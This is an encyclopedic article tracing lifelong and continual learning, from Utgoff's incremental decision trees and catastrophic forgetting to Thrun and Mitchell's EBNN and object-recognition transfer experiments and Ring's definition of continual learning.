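# Lifelong and never-ending learning systems: the work of Thrun and Ring, the NELL project, and the dispute over terms

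## Machine learning before lifelong learning: one task, one dataset

Lifelong learning is a branch of machine learning concerned with programs that learn many things in succession and get better at learning as they go. Two research programmes of the mid-1990s shaped it. Sebastian Thrun and Tom Mitchell used "lifelong learning" for a learner that faces a stream of related tasks and uses the earlier ones to learn the later ones from less data. Mark Ring used "continual learning" for an agent that keeps building more complex skills out of simpler ones, with no end point. In January 2010 Mitchell's group at Carnegie Mellon University started the Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL), a program that ran for years and was meant to read the web every day, a little better each time. Since about 2016 "continual learning" has more often meant training a model on a sequence of data without losing what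 it learned before, and researchers disagree about whether this newer sense of the term, "incremental learning" and "lifelong learning" describe one subject or several.

Thrun (1995), in *Lifelong Learning*, described virtually all machine learning around 1990 as learning "a single function based on a single data set". The usual learning program started from nothing each time. He pointed out that a person learning to drive, by contrast, already has years of practice with motor skills, traffic and language.

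### Why examples are never enough

The standard setting is supervised learning. An unknown function f: X → Y maps the set of possible inputs X to the set of possible outputs Y. The learner receives a training set of pairs (x, y), with y equal to f(x) apart from possible noise, and has to produce a function h that predicts well on inputs outside that set. When Y contains only "yes" and "no", people call the problem concept learning.

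A toy problem shows the difficulty. Utgoff (1989), in *Incremental Induction of Decision Trees*, used these eight examples, which come from earlier work by Ross Quinlan:

| Example | Height | Hair | Eyes | In the concept? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | short | blond | brown | no |
| 2 | tall | dark | brown | no |
| 3 | tall | blond | blue | yes |
| 4 | tall | dark | blue | no |
| 5 | short | dark | blue | no |
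| 6 | tall | red | blue | yes |
| 7 | tall | blond | brown | no |
| 8 | short | blond | blue | yes |

If the learner has only the first three examples, "has blue eyes" and "is tall and blond" both fit them perfectly. The two hypotheses disagree about example 4, and nothing in the first three examples favours either.

The problem gets worse if we allow every possible hypothesis. Two heights, three hair colours and two eye colours make 12 possible descriptions. Three have labels and nine do not, so 2⁹ = 512 functions agree with the data. For any unlabelled description, 256 of those functions give "yes" and 256 give "no", so a learner with no preference among them can only repeat its training data.

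Every learner that generalises must have some preference that does not come from the examples. Mitchell called this preference "bias" in a 1980 report, and Gordon and desJardins, in a survey of the subject, quote the definition as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", apart from strict consistency with the examples. Bias in this sense does not imply unfairness. In some programs it came from a human expert who wrote if-then rules, and in others it was implicit in the equations of the learning algorithm. Thrun remarks that it reflects both what the designer knows about the domain and what the designer doesn't know.

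A bias can be too narrow. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982) pointed out that if the language for stating hypotheses is fixed and wrong for the task, the learner may be unable to describe the concept, and therefore unable to learn it. For example, a learner that can only join attribute values with "and", as in "tall and blond", cannot fit all eight rows of the table. The three positive examples have only blue eyes in common, and negative examples 4 and 5 have blue eyes too. The learner needs to be able to express "blond or red". Utgoff and Mitchell suggested a framework in which the program would extend its own language. Thrun later proposed learning the bias from previous tasks, so his approach needs more than one task.

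### One example at a time

In the 1980s, "incremental learning" had a modest meaning. Utgoff distinguished nonincremental algorithms, which infer a concept once from the whole training set, from incremental ones, which revise their current concept, if necessary, each time a new example arrives. The aim was to save computation, since amending a hypothesis should take less work than building a new one after every observation.

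Utgoff's algorithm, ID5R, learns decision trees. Each internal node of a decision tree tests one attribute, each branch corresponds to one of its values, and each leaf gives a class. Quinlan's nonincremental ID3 algorithm picks the attribute for each node by asking how well it sorts the examples. If an attribute a splits p positive and n negative examples into groups with pⱼ positives and nⱼ negatives, its score is

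E(a) = Σⱼ [(pⱼ + nⱼ) / (p + n)] · I(pⱼ, nⱼ)

where I is the entropy of a group: 0 if all its members belong to one class, and 1 (with logarithms to base 2) if they split evenly. The lowest score wins.

After three examples, eye colour scores 0 because it separates the classes completely, while height and hair each score 0.67. The tree therefore tests eyes at the root, in effect adopting the rule "has blue eyes". This guess reflects the algorithm's bias, and example 4 shows that it is wrong. ID5R then adds a test of hair colour under the blue-eyed branch. After example 5, hair scores 0.40 and eyes 0.55, so hair should be at the root. ID5R rearranges the existing tree to move the hair test to the top, an operation Utgoff calls a pull-up, without recounting the old examples. After all eight rows, the tree classifies dark hair as "no", red hair as "yes", and blond hair by eye colour.

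(Bias hasn't gone away at this point. The tree would classify a red-haired person with brown eyes as "yes", on the strength of one red-haired example who had blue eyes. The rule "blue eyes and hair that isn't dark" also fits all eight rows and gives "no".)

The earlier ID4 algorithm, by Jeffrey Schlimmer and Douglas Fisher, discarded everything below a node whenever a different attribute became the best one to split on there. For some concepts, the best attribute keeps changing. One example is whether an even number of three yes/no variables are true, where no variable is better at the root than the others. If ID4 receives the eight possible examples repeatedly in a fixed order, it keeps discarding its subtrees and never learns the concept.

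ID5R avoids this by storing the training examples inside the tree. Given the same data and the same way of breaking ties, it ends with the tree ID3 would have built. In the worst case, its bookkeeping grows in proportion to the number of examples, while the work of rebuilding from scratch each time grows with the square of that number. The drawback is that ID5R's bookkeeping also grows exponentially with the number of attributes. All eight examples concern one concept, which matters more for the history of lifelong learning. ID5R would start a second concept with an empty tree and carry over nothing from the first.

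### The arithmetic experiment

Neural networks of the same period did not store their training examples. A neural network is a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, and the standard training method, backpropagation, changes the weights slightly to reduce the error on the current data. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed that when the data arrive in blocks, training on a new block can erase what the network learned from earlier ones.

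McCloskey and Cohen's network did single-digit arithmetic. *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* (Hetherington and Seidenberg, 1989) describes it as having 28 input units (12 for each digit and four for the operation), 50 units in a middle layer and 24 output units for the tens and ones digits of the answer. When McCloskey and Cohen mixed all the sums together, the network learned them. They then taught the sums in stages, more as a school would. They first trained the network on the 17 "ones" sums, 1+1 to 9+1 and 1+2 to 1+9, until it made no mistakes, and then on the 17 "twos" sums alone.

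After one pass through the twos, the network's score on the ones fell from 100% to 57%, and after a second it fell to 30%. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that the score dropped to 20% within five passes, 1% after ten, and zero by the fifteenth. French compares this with experiments from 1959 in which people who learned a second list of word pairs forgot the first list gradually. Because the network's loss is so abrupt by comparison, it is called catastrophic forgetting, or catastrophic interference.

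French explains it geometrically, treating each weight as one dimension, so that the network's state is a point in a very large space. Training on the ones moves the network to a point where it gets the ones right, and training on the twos moves it to a point where it gets the twos right. The procedure doesn't search for a point that suits both.

The stability–plasticity problem is the general difficulty of learning from new data without losing what was learned before. A network with one shared set of weights adapts easily but retains earlier learning poorly. French attributes both this forgetting and the network's ability to generalise to the shared weights.

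Hetherington and Seidenberg rebuilt the network, using 16 "ones" sums and 16 "twos" sums with no overlap, and found the same collapse. The average number of ones sums it got right fell from 16 to 8.6 after one pass through the twos and to 2.8 after five. They doubted that the network had lost the ones completely, so after 40 passes through the twos they retrained it on a mixture of ones and new "threes" sums. Accuracy on the ones rose from 12.5% to 86.3% in three passes. They concluded that much of the old knowledge had survived in the weights, and that the collapse depended on a rigid training scheme unlike anything children go through.

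The speed of that recovery is weaker evidence of retained learning than it looks, because over the first five passes the network did about as well on the threes, which it had never seen. Over the first 25 passes, however, it made significantly fewer errors on the ones, while a control network trained on both sets from the start showed no such difference. This is better evidence that the network retained some of what it had learned. French adds that later work found cases of more severe loss. Researchers were proposing remedies by 1990, and the problem came to dominate the field after 2016.

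A more basic objection is that the ones and the twos should never have counted as two tasks. Ruiz-Garcia (2021), in *Model architecture can transform catastrophic forgetting into positive transfer*, notes that we wouldn't credit a child with knowing addition unless the child could add any two numbers. He built a network with only 16 adjustable parameters. It works through two binary numbers digit by digit and carries, so training only has to find what to write and what to carry in each case. He trained it for 2,000 steps on the ones and then 2,000 on the twos. The error on both sets fell during the first phase and kept falling during the second. Two parameters hardly moved, because neither set contains a sum like 3+3, in which a column has two 1s and a carried 1.

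This works because the designer already knew how to add and built most of the procedure in. Nobody can do the same for recognising a shoe in a photograph, so the method has limited use as a general solution. It does show that what counts as a separate task depends partly on the learner's bias, since learning some sums interfered with others in McCloskey and Cohen's network, while the same sums all trained a single skill in Ruiz-Garcia's.

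### When nobody supplies the labels

Supervised learning needs people to label examples, which is expensive. Bootstrap learning reduces this work by training a model on a few labelled examples, using it to label more data, and training again on those labels.

Say we want a list of cities and start with Dublin, Lyon and Osaka. The program searches a large body of text for phrases that occur around these names and finds "a weekend in ___". It uses that phrase to add Vienna, correctly, and Tuscany, which is not a city. In the next round it finds "the vineyards of ___" around Tuscany and adds Burgundy and Rioja. In this process, called semantic drift, each mistake becomes training data for the next round, and after enough rounds the program is collecting wine regions instead of cities.

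Murphy and Curran (2007), in *Experiments in Mutual Exclusion Bootstrapping*, study a remedy for drift in which a program learns several categories in parallel and can assign each item to only one. If the program is also collecting regions and has already listed Tuscany as one, it can't add Tuscany to the city list. NELL used bootstrap learning at a much larger scale, and drift was the main danger its designers had to plan for.

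In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from numerical rewards instead of labelled examples. It starts in some state, chooses an action, receives a reward, and moves to a new state. In a maze, the state might be the square the agent occupies, the actions are the four directions, and the reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. Nobody tells the agent which move was right, and most moves, including good ones, receive a reward of 0.

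Christopher Watkins proposed a method for this in 1989 called Q-learning. The agent keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for each action a in each state s. The entry is an estimate of the total future reward from taking that action and then acting as well as possible, with distant rewards counting for less than near ones. After each move, which yields reward r and leads to state s′, the agent updates one entry:

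Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state. The learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves, and the discount γ, a number below 1, sets how much a delay reduces the value of a reward.

In a straight corridor with α = 1, γ = 0.9 and every entry starting at zero, only the entry for the final move changes the first time the agent reaches the goal, rising to 1. On the next run the entry for the move before it rises to 0.9, and on the run after that the entry for the move before that one rises to 0.81. Value spreads backwards from the goal in this way until the agent can find the shortest route from any square, without a map, by taking the action with the highest entry. Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved in *Q-Learning* that the estimates converge to the correct values with probability 1, provided that the agent keeps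 trying every action in every state and the table has a separate entry for each state-action pair.

That guarantee covers one maze with one goal. If the goal moves to another corner, most of the table is wrong, even though the walls haven't moved. Each entry depends on both the layout of the maze and the position of the goal, so the algorithm can't keep what it learned about the layout and relearn only the goal's position.

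## Thrun and Mitchell's lifelong learning, 1993–1996

Knowledge of what each action does stays true when the goal changes, unlike the values in a Q-learning table, so an agent that learns it separately can reuse it on the next task. Thrun and Mitchell built lifelong learners for robots on this idea, then looked for something similar in object recognition.

The usual citation for lifelong learning is Thrun and Mitchell (1995), *Lifelong Robot Learning*, published in the journal *Robotics and Autonomous Systems* in July 1995. The idea is at least two years older. In their September 1994 technical report, *Learning One More Thing*, Thrun and Mitchell (1994) credit the lifelong learning framework to their own 1993 paper, which was probably *Lifelong Robot Learning* itself. In another 1994 paper, Thrun lists *Lifelong Robot Learning* as forthcoming in the journal and as a 1993 technical report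 from the University of Bonn.

Thrun and Mitchell proposed that a robot learn once the regularities that its tasks share, and use them as a bias on later tasks. A robot that learns by trial and error has to move through real rooms in real time, and harder tasks need more trials. If it starts every task from nothing, it has to do all of this practice each time. But a robot's tasks have a lot in common, since its sensors and motors stay the same and it often works in the same building. Thrun and Mitchell even called transfer essential if robots are to learn control in complex settings within a moderate time.

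Thrun and Mitchell presented two approaches to lifelong learning, both of which store knowledge about the robot and its environments that doesn't depend on the current task. They evaluated the approaches on a HERO-2000 mobile robot, with tasks that included navigating unknown indoor environments and a simple find-and-fetch task.

Other papers from the same years give examples of such knowledge. Thrun (1993), in *Exploration and Model Building in Mobile Robot Domains*, described COLUMBUS, a robot that had to explore and map unfamiliar places without hitting anything. Two neural networks encoded the characteristics of its sensors and of typical environments, and once they were trained, the same robot could use them in different environments. Thrun and Mitchell also wanted transfer between different tasks in the same environment, so they developed explanation-based neural network learning (EBNN).

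### Learning from slopes

In explanation-based learning, a method from the 1980s, a program used hand-written rules to work out why a single example had succeeded, then kept only the features that mattered to the outcome. The rules normally had to be complete and correct. In *Explanation-Based Neural Network Learning for Robot Control* (1993), Mitchell and Thrun replaced the rules with neural networks. The robot trains these networks from its own experience, so they may be wrong.

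For a robot, these networks are action models. There is one for each action, and it predicts from the current state s what state s′ will follow. The robot then has to learn Q(s, a), the expected future reward of each action, as in Q-learning, but with a function that can generalise between states in place of a table. After each episode, EBNN goes through three steps:

1. **Explain.** The robot goes back over the states and actions it has just recorded, and uses the action models to predict each state from the one before it.
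2. **Analyse.** A neural network is a differentiable function, so the program can calculate how much each predicted state, and in the end the reward, would change if an earlier state had been slightly different. These rates of change are the slopes.
3. **Learn.** The program adjusts Q to fit the observed values and the calculated slopes together.

The calculation in the second step is the chain rule of calculus. In an episode with three actions, the slope at the starting state s₁ is

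∂R/∂s₁ = (∂R/∂s₃) · (∂s₃/∂s₂) · (∂s₂/∂s₁)

where R is the final reward and each factor on the right comes from one action model.

In a simple example, the state is a single number, the angle in degrees between the robot's heading and the target. An episode of two actions starts at 10 degrees and ends with a reward of 100. The model of the last action predicts that each extra degree before that action would have reduced the reward by 2 points. The model of the first action predicts that each extra degree at the start would have left an extra half degree after that action. An extra degree at the start would therefore have reduced the reward by 2 × 0.5 = 1 point. For this starting state, ordinary training would give the network only the first action's value, 100. EBNN also gives it the slope near that state, a drop of about 1 point per degree, so one episode also provides information about states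 the robot never visited.

When Q is itself a neural network, training minimises a combined error,

E = Σ (E_value + η · E_slope)

where the sum runs over the training examples and η sets how much the slopes count. Backpropagation handles the values, and an extension of it by Patrice Simard and colleagues, called Tangent-Prop, handles the slopes.

A bad action model gives bad slopes, so Mitchell and Thrun check each prediction from the "explain" step against what the robot observed. A prediction with error δ has an accuracy of 1 − δ/δ_max, where δ_max is the largest possible error. The program multiplies these accuracies over the rest of the episode and weights the slope by the product. With accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8 over two steps, for example, the slope counts for 0.72 of its normal weight. Mitchell and Thrun admit that this is a heuristic, since a model can predict a state accurately and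 still be wrong about the slope there.

Thrun and Mitchell tested EBNN on a simulated robot with five actions that had to reach a goal while avoiding the walls and one obstacle. They prepared nine sets of action models, trained on 5 to 8,192 examples per action. Better models led to faster learning, and with the worst models the robot did about as well as with none. This is the desired behaviour, but each curve averages only three runs, and the simulation had no noise.

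### Ten minutes with Xavier

The best-known robot result came from a different machine, Xavier, at Carnegie Mellon. Thrun (1994) reports in *A Lifelong Learning Perspective for Mobile Robot Control* that Xavier learned to drive to a marked object in an ordinary laboratory in less than ten minutes of operation.

Xavier had 24 sonar sensors, a laser range finder and a colour camera. The program turned their readings into 46 numbers, 12 of which gave the horizontal direction of the marker. Every three seconds it chose one of seven actions, from sharp turns to driving straight ahead. An episode ended with a reward of 100 if the robot stopped in front of the marker and −100 if it lost sight of it. Hand-written routines prevented collisions and tracked the marker, so the robot didn't have to learn to do either.

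When the marker stayed in one place, Xavier learned the task in fewer than 19 episodes with action models and 24 without them. When Xavier had to reach the marker anywhere in the room, it needed fewer than 25 episodes with the models and fewer than 35 without. The models made a useful but modest difference in these tests, and a much larger one in situations outside the training experience. When Thrun moved the marker after training or put large obstacles in the robot's path for the first time, the robot consistently failed without action models but succeeded more than 90% of the time with them.

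The ten minutes exclude the time needed to collect data for the action models. Thrun used about 800 examples at first and eventually 3,000, which would take two and a half hours to collect at three seconds per action. He notes that almost all of them were a by-product of other experiments with the robot. That is a fair defence if the robot goes on to learn many tasks, but here it learned only one. Thrun writes that he and his colleagues had "not yet studied robot control in the context of multiple tasks in practice". Each model also predicted the immediate reward, which is specific to reaching this marker, so a new task would have required relearning that part. The experiment shows that a robot can learn faster when it already knows the effects of its actions, but not that it gets better over a series of tasks.

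### Learning a bias from earlier tasks

Object recognition was easier to study in this way, because a researcher can collect pictures of several objects and treat each object as a task. Thrun and Mitchell did this in 1994, and Thrun gave the fullest account in a technical report of November 1995, *Lifelong Learning: A Case Study*. In 1996 a short conference version followed, Thrun's *Is Learning The n-th Thing Any Easier Than Learning The First?*

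Thrun's motivation was partly psychological. People can often learn a concept from a single example, even when they have to pick out the relevant features from a huge number of irrelevant ones. People are also better at recognising new faces the right way up than upside down, which suggests that they apply what they learned from earlier faces. (Thrun adds that evolution might have built this ability in, in which case the learning took place over a much longer period.)

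The formal setting is a sequence of functions f₁, f₂, …, fₙ, one for each task. Each takes a picture and returns 1 if it shows the object in question and 0 if it doesn't. For the new task n, the learner has a training set Xₙ, which may be very small. It also has the labelled data from every earlier task, X₁ to Xₙ₋₁, which Thrun calls the support sets. The learner can't just add these to the new training set, because a 1 in the hat data means "this is a hat" and would be the wrong label for a task about shoes. The support sets can help only through something that all the tasks share. In object recognition, this might be the fact that an object remains the same object when it moves, turns, or is lit differently.

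Thrun distinguishes two levels of learning:

| | Base level | Meta level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One example | a picture with its label | the whole dataset of one earlier task |
| Training data | the pictures for the new task | all the support sets |
| What the learner looks for | one function | a set of functions to choose from |
| The target | fₙ | F, the family from which all the tasks come |

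The meta level therefore produces a bias for the base level. The twelve descriptions of people by height, hair and eye colour show how much this can help. With three labelled examples and no bias, 512 functions were still possible. Suppose the learner has data from several earlier concepts about the same people, and height never made a difference to any of them. If it rules out every function that depends on height, only six combinations of hair and eye colour remain. The three examples settle three of these, which leaves 2³ = 8 functions. The learner can now also correctly classify two people it has not seen, the tall one with blond hair and brown eyes and the short one with blond hair and blue eyes.

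The learner might be wrong, since the next concept could be "tall". It also needs some reason to consider everyone's height instead of, say, only the height of red-haired people. Thrun accepts that bias-free learning is impossible at the meta level, just as it is at the base level. The support sets also contain no counterexamples at the meta level, because the learner sees several functions that belong to F but never one that doesn't.

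Earlier programs had also learned a bias. VBMS, a 1987 program by Larry Rendell and colleagues, picked a learning algorithm for each new problem based on how the available algorithms had done on related ones. Thrun objected that such programs could choose only among a small number of algorithms or settings, so they had little to learn. He wanted the meta level to learn something as rich as the effects of rotation and lighting on a picture.

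### Learned representations and the comparator

Thrun started from two standard methods that store their training examples and do nothing until someone asks about a new picture. Nearest neighbour finds the stored picture most similar to the new one and returns its label. Shepard's method averages all the stored labels and gives closer pictures more weight:

s(x) = [Σ yᵢ / (‖x − xᵢ‖ + ε)] / [Σ 1 / (‖x − xᵢ‖ + ε)]

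where ‖x − xᵢ‖ is the distance between two pictures and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Both depend heavily on that distance, and comparing pictures pixel by pixel gives a poor one. Two photographs of the same shoe in different corners of the frame can be further apart than photographs of a shoe and a hammer in the same corner.

One of Thrun's remedies is to convert each picture x into a new representation g(x) before measuring distances. A neural network computes g, and training on the support sets minimises

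The formula adds up the distances between g(x) and g(x′) for pairs of pictures of the same object, then subtracts the sum of those distances for pairs made up of an example and a counterexample.

This moves pictures of the same object closer together and pictures of different objects further apart. The hope is that a network that does this for bottles, hats and hammers will also do it for shoes.

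His other remedy replaces the distance with a comparator network d, which takes two pictures and estimates the probability that they show the same object, whatever the object is. Thrun and Mitchell had introduced it in 1994 as the "invariance network". It trains on pairs of pictures from the same support set. Two pictures of a hat form a pair labelled 1, and a picture of a hat and a picture of something else form a pair labelled 0. Two pictures that are both "not a hat" can't be used, because they might show the same thing or two different things. Pairing also increases the number of training examples. A support set with 100 examples and 100 counterexamples yields 30,000 usable ordered pairs, although Thrun and Mitchell used only 800 pairs for training.

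The comparator assumes that two pictures never count as the same in one task and different in another, which they call the invariance property. This holds if each task is to recognise a distinct object, but not if one task is to recognise hats and another is to recognise blue things, because a blue hat and a blue bottle count as the same only in the second task.

With a single picture of a shoe, the learner can classify a new picture by comparing the two. With several, it has to combine their votes, and Thrun derives the following rule from Bayes' theorem:

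belief = 1 − 1 / (1 + Π [d(x, xᵢ) / (1 − d(x, xᵢ))])

where the product runs over the stored pictures of the object. The ratio d/(1 − d) expresses each output as odds. If the comparator gives 0.8 for one shoe picture and 0.7 for another, the odds are 0.8/0.2 = 4 and 0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.33. Their product is 9.3, and the belief is 9.3/10.3, or 0.90. So two fairly confident votes combine into a more confident verdict. If a third picture gives 0.3, its odds of 0.43 exactly cancel the 0.7, and the belief returns to 0.80. The rule treats the errors of the different votes as independent. Two nearly identical photographs of the shoe would count twice, though the second adds almost nothing.

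EBNN can also use the comparator. If x′ is a known picture of a shoe, then d(z, x′) is already a rough shoe recogniser for any picture z. The program differentiates d(z, x′) with respect to the pixels of z to get slopes for each training picture. A pixel that doesn't affect an object's identity should have a slope near zero. A new network then learns to recognise shoes from both the labels and these slopes, much as Xavier's networks learned from rewards and slopes. The labels can override the comparator if it is wrong.

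The best of Thrun and Mitchell's early comparators judged 62.0% of test pairs correctly, where guessing would give 50%, but only 53.2% of pairs involving the shoe and the sunglasses, which it hadn't seen in training. They then added ten outputs trained to name the object in each of the two pictures, and discarded these outputs after training. Accuracy on pairs rose to 79.5%, probably because naming and comparing objects need similar internal features, so each task improves the features available to the other. Rich Caruana was developing the same technique at the time under the name multitask learning.

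### Shoe or sunglasses?

For the experiment, Thrun and Mitchell took 700 colour photographs, 100 each of a bottle, a hat, a hammer, a drinks can, a book, a shoe and a pair of sunglasses. Every object lay against plain white cardboard. They varied its position and orientation, and for half of the pictures they also moved the light, which sometimes made the object look black. They shrank each picture to 10 by 10 pixels and used a value for colour, brightness and saturation at each pixel, so the input was 300 numbers. They often had difficulty recognising the objects at this size.

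The new task was always to tell the shoe from the sunglasses. The support sets covered the other five objects. In the main test of the 1995 report, each method received one picture of the shoe and one of the sunglasses, and the transfer methods could also use the 500 pictures of other objects. Thrun repeated this 100 times with different random conditions and ran further tests with up to 20 training pictures.

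| Method | Uses earlier tasks? | Accuracy, 2 pictures | Accuracy, 20 pictures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nearest neighbour | no | 60.4% | 81.0% |
| Shepard's method | no | 60.4% | 70.5% |
| Backpropagation | no | 59.7% | 88.4% |
| Shepard's method with learned representation | yes | 74.4% | 81.7% |
| Comparator | yes | 75.2% | 87.3% |
| Backpropagation with shared representation | yes | 62.1% | not reported |
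| EBNN | yes | 74.8% | 90.8% |

(Nearest neighbour and Shepard's method score the same with two pictures because they make the same decisions. With one example of each class, both just choose the closer one.)

With two pictures, the methods without transfer reached at most about 60%, while three of the transfer methods reached about 75%. Those three work quite differently, but their results did not differ by a statistically significant amount. Thrun concluded that transfer mattered more than the choice of algorithm, and wrote that the transfer methods did better "across the board".

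That claim is too strong. Backpropagation with a shared representation trains one network on all the tasks together, with a common middle layer. It scored 62.1%, which is barely distinguishable from plain backpropagation and not significantly better than nearest neighbour. Thrun mentions this method as an exception when he sorts the others into two groups, but the general claim doesn't account for it. The exception is odd because training on several tasks in one network had made the comparator work a year earlier. Access to data from earlier tasks is evidently not enough, and how a method uses the data matters a great deal.

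Results also varied widely between runs. The comparator's standard deviation over the 100 runs was 18.9 percentage points and EBNN's was 11.1, so EBNN was the safer choice although their averages were nearly equal. In one run that Thrun and Mitchell describe, the shoe and the sunglasses happened to be in different parts of the frame. Plain backpropagation learned to distinguish them by location and classified 52.5% of the test pictures correctly. EBNN classified 85.5% correctly because the slopes made it much less sensitive to location.

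Transfer helped less as the number of training pictures grew. With two pictures of each object, EBNN's lead over backpropagation was still large, at 82.9% against 64.8%. With 20 pictures in total, it was 90.8% against 88.4%, and plain backpropagation had overtaken both the comparator and the learned representation. Thrun still counts these results in favour of transfer because each transfer method beats the conventional method it extends. That is true of his figures, but someone with 20 pictures and a free choice of method would gain only 2.4 points from the five earlier tasks.

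To see what the comparator had learned, Thrun and Mitchell examined the size of its slopes and found that colour had almost twice the influence of saturation or brightness. When they removed colour from the pictures, EBNN's accuracy fell from about 75% to 57.9%. Removing brightness did no harm, and removing saturation did very little. So a large part of the transferred knowledge was that colour matters. This was sensible to learn from a green bottle, a red can and a yellow book, but the experimenters had chosen the objects because colour and size would help to tell them apart. Without colour, EBNN still beat plain backpropagation by 5.5 points, which is some evidence that it had also learned other things.

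Thrun also varied the number of support sets, and EBNN scored between 73% and 75% with two to five of them. With an untrained comparator, whose slopes were random, it fell to 60.7%, about the same as plain backpropagation. The comparator on its own fell further, to below 66% with two support sets and to 50% when untrained, which is worse than ordinary nearest neighbour. Bad transferred knowledge can thus substantially reduce accuracy if the method cannot override it.

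The experiment's main weakness is its single new task. The 100 repetitions make it fairly certain that transfer helped in telling this shoe from these sunglasses after seeing these five objects. But they provide little evidence of how often transfer would help with other objects, and no evidence of whether the fiftieth task would be easier than the sixth.

### How many examples transfer can save

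Thrun also gives a mathematical argument for why transfer should work, which doesn't depend on any particular algorithm. The learner starts with a finite set H of candidate functions. The tasks might share any of m properties, such as "rotating the picture makes no difference". The argument assumes that each property holds for a fraction p of the functions in H, that the properties are independent, and that the learner can check without error whether a property holds in a support set.

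If l properties hold in all n − 1 support sets, the learner assumes that the new function has them too and discards every function in H that lacks any of them. Because the properties are independent, a fraction pˡ of H remains.

The danger is that one of the properties held in the earlier tasks by coincidence, and that the new function lacks it. A property that isn't a real feature of the family holds for any one earlier function with probability p, and therefore for all n − 1 of them with probability pⁿ⁻¹. There are at most mˡ ways to choose l properties out of m, so the probability of wrongly discarding the new function is at most

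pⁿ⁻¹ · mˡ

In Thrun's example, p = 0.01, l = 3, m = 100, and there are ten support sets. The set of functions shrinks by a factor of a million, and the probability of a mistake is at most 10⁻²⁰ × 10⁶ = 10⁻¹⁴. (The bound is looser than necessary. A mistake requires at least one false property to pass all the checks and there are only m candidates, so m · pⁿ⁻¹, or 10⁻¹⁸, would also do.)

To turn this into a number of examples, Thrun uses a standard theorem by Anselm Blumer and colleagues. Call a function bad if it's wrong on more than a fraction ε of future cases. A bad function agrees with one random example with probability less than 1 − ε, and with N independent examples with probability less than (1 − ε)ᴺ. There are at most |H| bad functions, so the probability that any of them fits all the data is less than |H|(1 − ε)ᴺ. To keep this below δ, it is enough to have

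N ≥ [ln |H| + ln (1/δ)] / [−ln (1 − ε)]

With |H| = 10⁸, δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, this gives (18.42 + 2.30) / 0.01005, or about 2,061.9 examples. After transfer, |H| is 100, which gives (4.61 + 2.30) / 0.01005, or about 687.3. The eleventh task therefore needs a third as many examples as the first for the same guarantee.

Reducing the number of functions by a factor of a million cuts the number of examples needed by only two thirds, because N depends on the logarithm of |H|. The calculation also does not explain the 75% accuracy in the shoe experiment, where two pictures were enough for a large improvement. The theorem gives a number of examples that is always sufficient, but in practice a learner may need far fewer.

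The assumption that the properties are independent is also optimistic. If the three properties are that rotating a picture by 10, 20 or 30 degrees doesn't change the function's output, any function with the first property also has the other two, because rotating by 20 or 30 degrees is the same as rotating by 10 degrees two or three times. Together they shrink H by a factor of 100 instead of a million, so the learner needs about 1,604 examples instead of 687. The earlier tasks have to be independent too. If all ten support sets come from photographs taken in the same room, a coincidence that affects one is likely to affect them all, and the chance of being misled could be close to p instead of p¹⁰.

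Thrun calls the error-free checker "somewhat unrealistic", since with noisy data it might need enormous support sets. If the checker makes a mistake 10% of the time, independently for each support set, a false property passes a given check with probability 0.108 instead of 0.01. Passing all ten is still very unlikely, and the bound on wrongly discarding the new function rises only to about 0.0002. But the probability that all three true properties pass their ten checks each is only 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. So a learner that requires perfect agreement would usually keep the right function among its candidates but lose much of the saving. A practical method would have to tolerate some disagreement between support sets, which Thrun's proof doesn't cover.

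### Related tasks and stored data

Thrun's methods all treat every earlier task as related to the new one in the same way. He gave a counterexample himself, a set of tasks in which some require identifying an object and others require locating it. Location is irrelevant to identifying the object, but a comparator that had learned to ignore it would be harmful for the tasks that require locating the object. He regarded finding out which tasks are related, and how, as a key open problem, and was already working with Joseph O'Sullivan on methods for cases where most of the support sets are unrelated to the new task.

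A second restriction, which matters more for the later history of the field, is that the learner kept all the data from every earlier task and could go back to them at any time. Thrun states this assumption at the start, and at the end calls it "clearly impractical" when there are many support sets. Training a network on one task after another would remove the need to store old data, but he warns that networks trained this way may quickly forget what they learned before, as McCloskey and Cohen's had. He leaves the design of incremental lifelong learners to future research.

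Forgetting couldn't occur in the shoe experiment, because Thrun and Mitchell trained the comparator on all five support sets together and a separate network learned to recognise the shoe. They didn't go back to test the earlier objects after the shoe, since nothing in the procedure could have changed the results. The robot Xavier avoided forgetting in a similar way. Thrun trained its action models first and then froze them, and while Xavier learned to reach the marker, it stored all its past episodes and replayed them after each new one. Researchers still disagree about whether a learner that keeps all its data should count as continual. Thrun and Mitchell wanted to know how much learning an old task could help with a new one, and keeping the data let them study this separately from forgetting.

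## Ring's continual learning, 1994–2005

Meanwhile, Mark Ring, a doctoral student at the University of Texas at Austin, was working on a learner that, unlike Thrun's object recognisers, kept no datasets from earlier tasks. He wanted an agent that would keep learning throughout one continuous life, using only its sensations, actions and rewards.

In his August 1994 dissertation, *Continual Learning in Reinforcement Environments*, Ring defined continual learning as "the constant development of complex behaviors with no final end in mind". He concluded that a continual-learning agent has to learn hierarchically, because otherwise it can't build on what it learned at earlier stages. *Dissecting Continual Learning a Structural and Data Analysis* (2023), a doctoral thesis, credits him with coining the term but defines it as learning over time without forgetting. Ring's definition doesn't mention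 forgetting. An agent has to retain skills to build on them, but he cared mainly about what those skills make possible later.

Ring later posed the research question as a thought experiment on his home page. If you could give an agent one algorithm at the start and then never intervene again, what should the algorithm contain so that the agent keeps improving?

In a 1997 journal article he listed seven properties of a continual learner:

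- It is an autonomous agent, which senses its surroundings, acts, and responds to rewards.
- It can learn tasks in which the right action depends on what it sensed earlier.
- It learns behaviours and skills while it is solving its tasks.
- It learns incrementally. It has no fixed training set, and it learns at every time step.
- It learns hierarchically, so that it can later extend or modify the skills it learns now.
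- It is a black box. People train it only through its senses, actions and rewards, and never adjust its internals by hand.
- It has no final task. What it learns now may or may not be useful later, depending on what comes next.

Ring's continual learning is narrower than Thrun and Mitchell's lifelong learning. Thrun's shoe recogniser took no actions and had a fixed training set, so it wouldn't qualify as continual learning. The robot Xavier was an agent, but Thrun froze its action models before it learned to reach the marker, so part of it had stopped learning.

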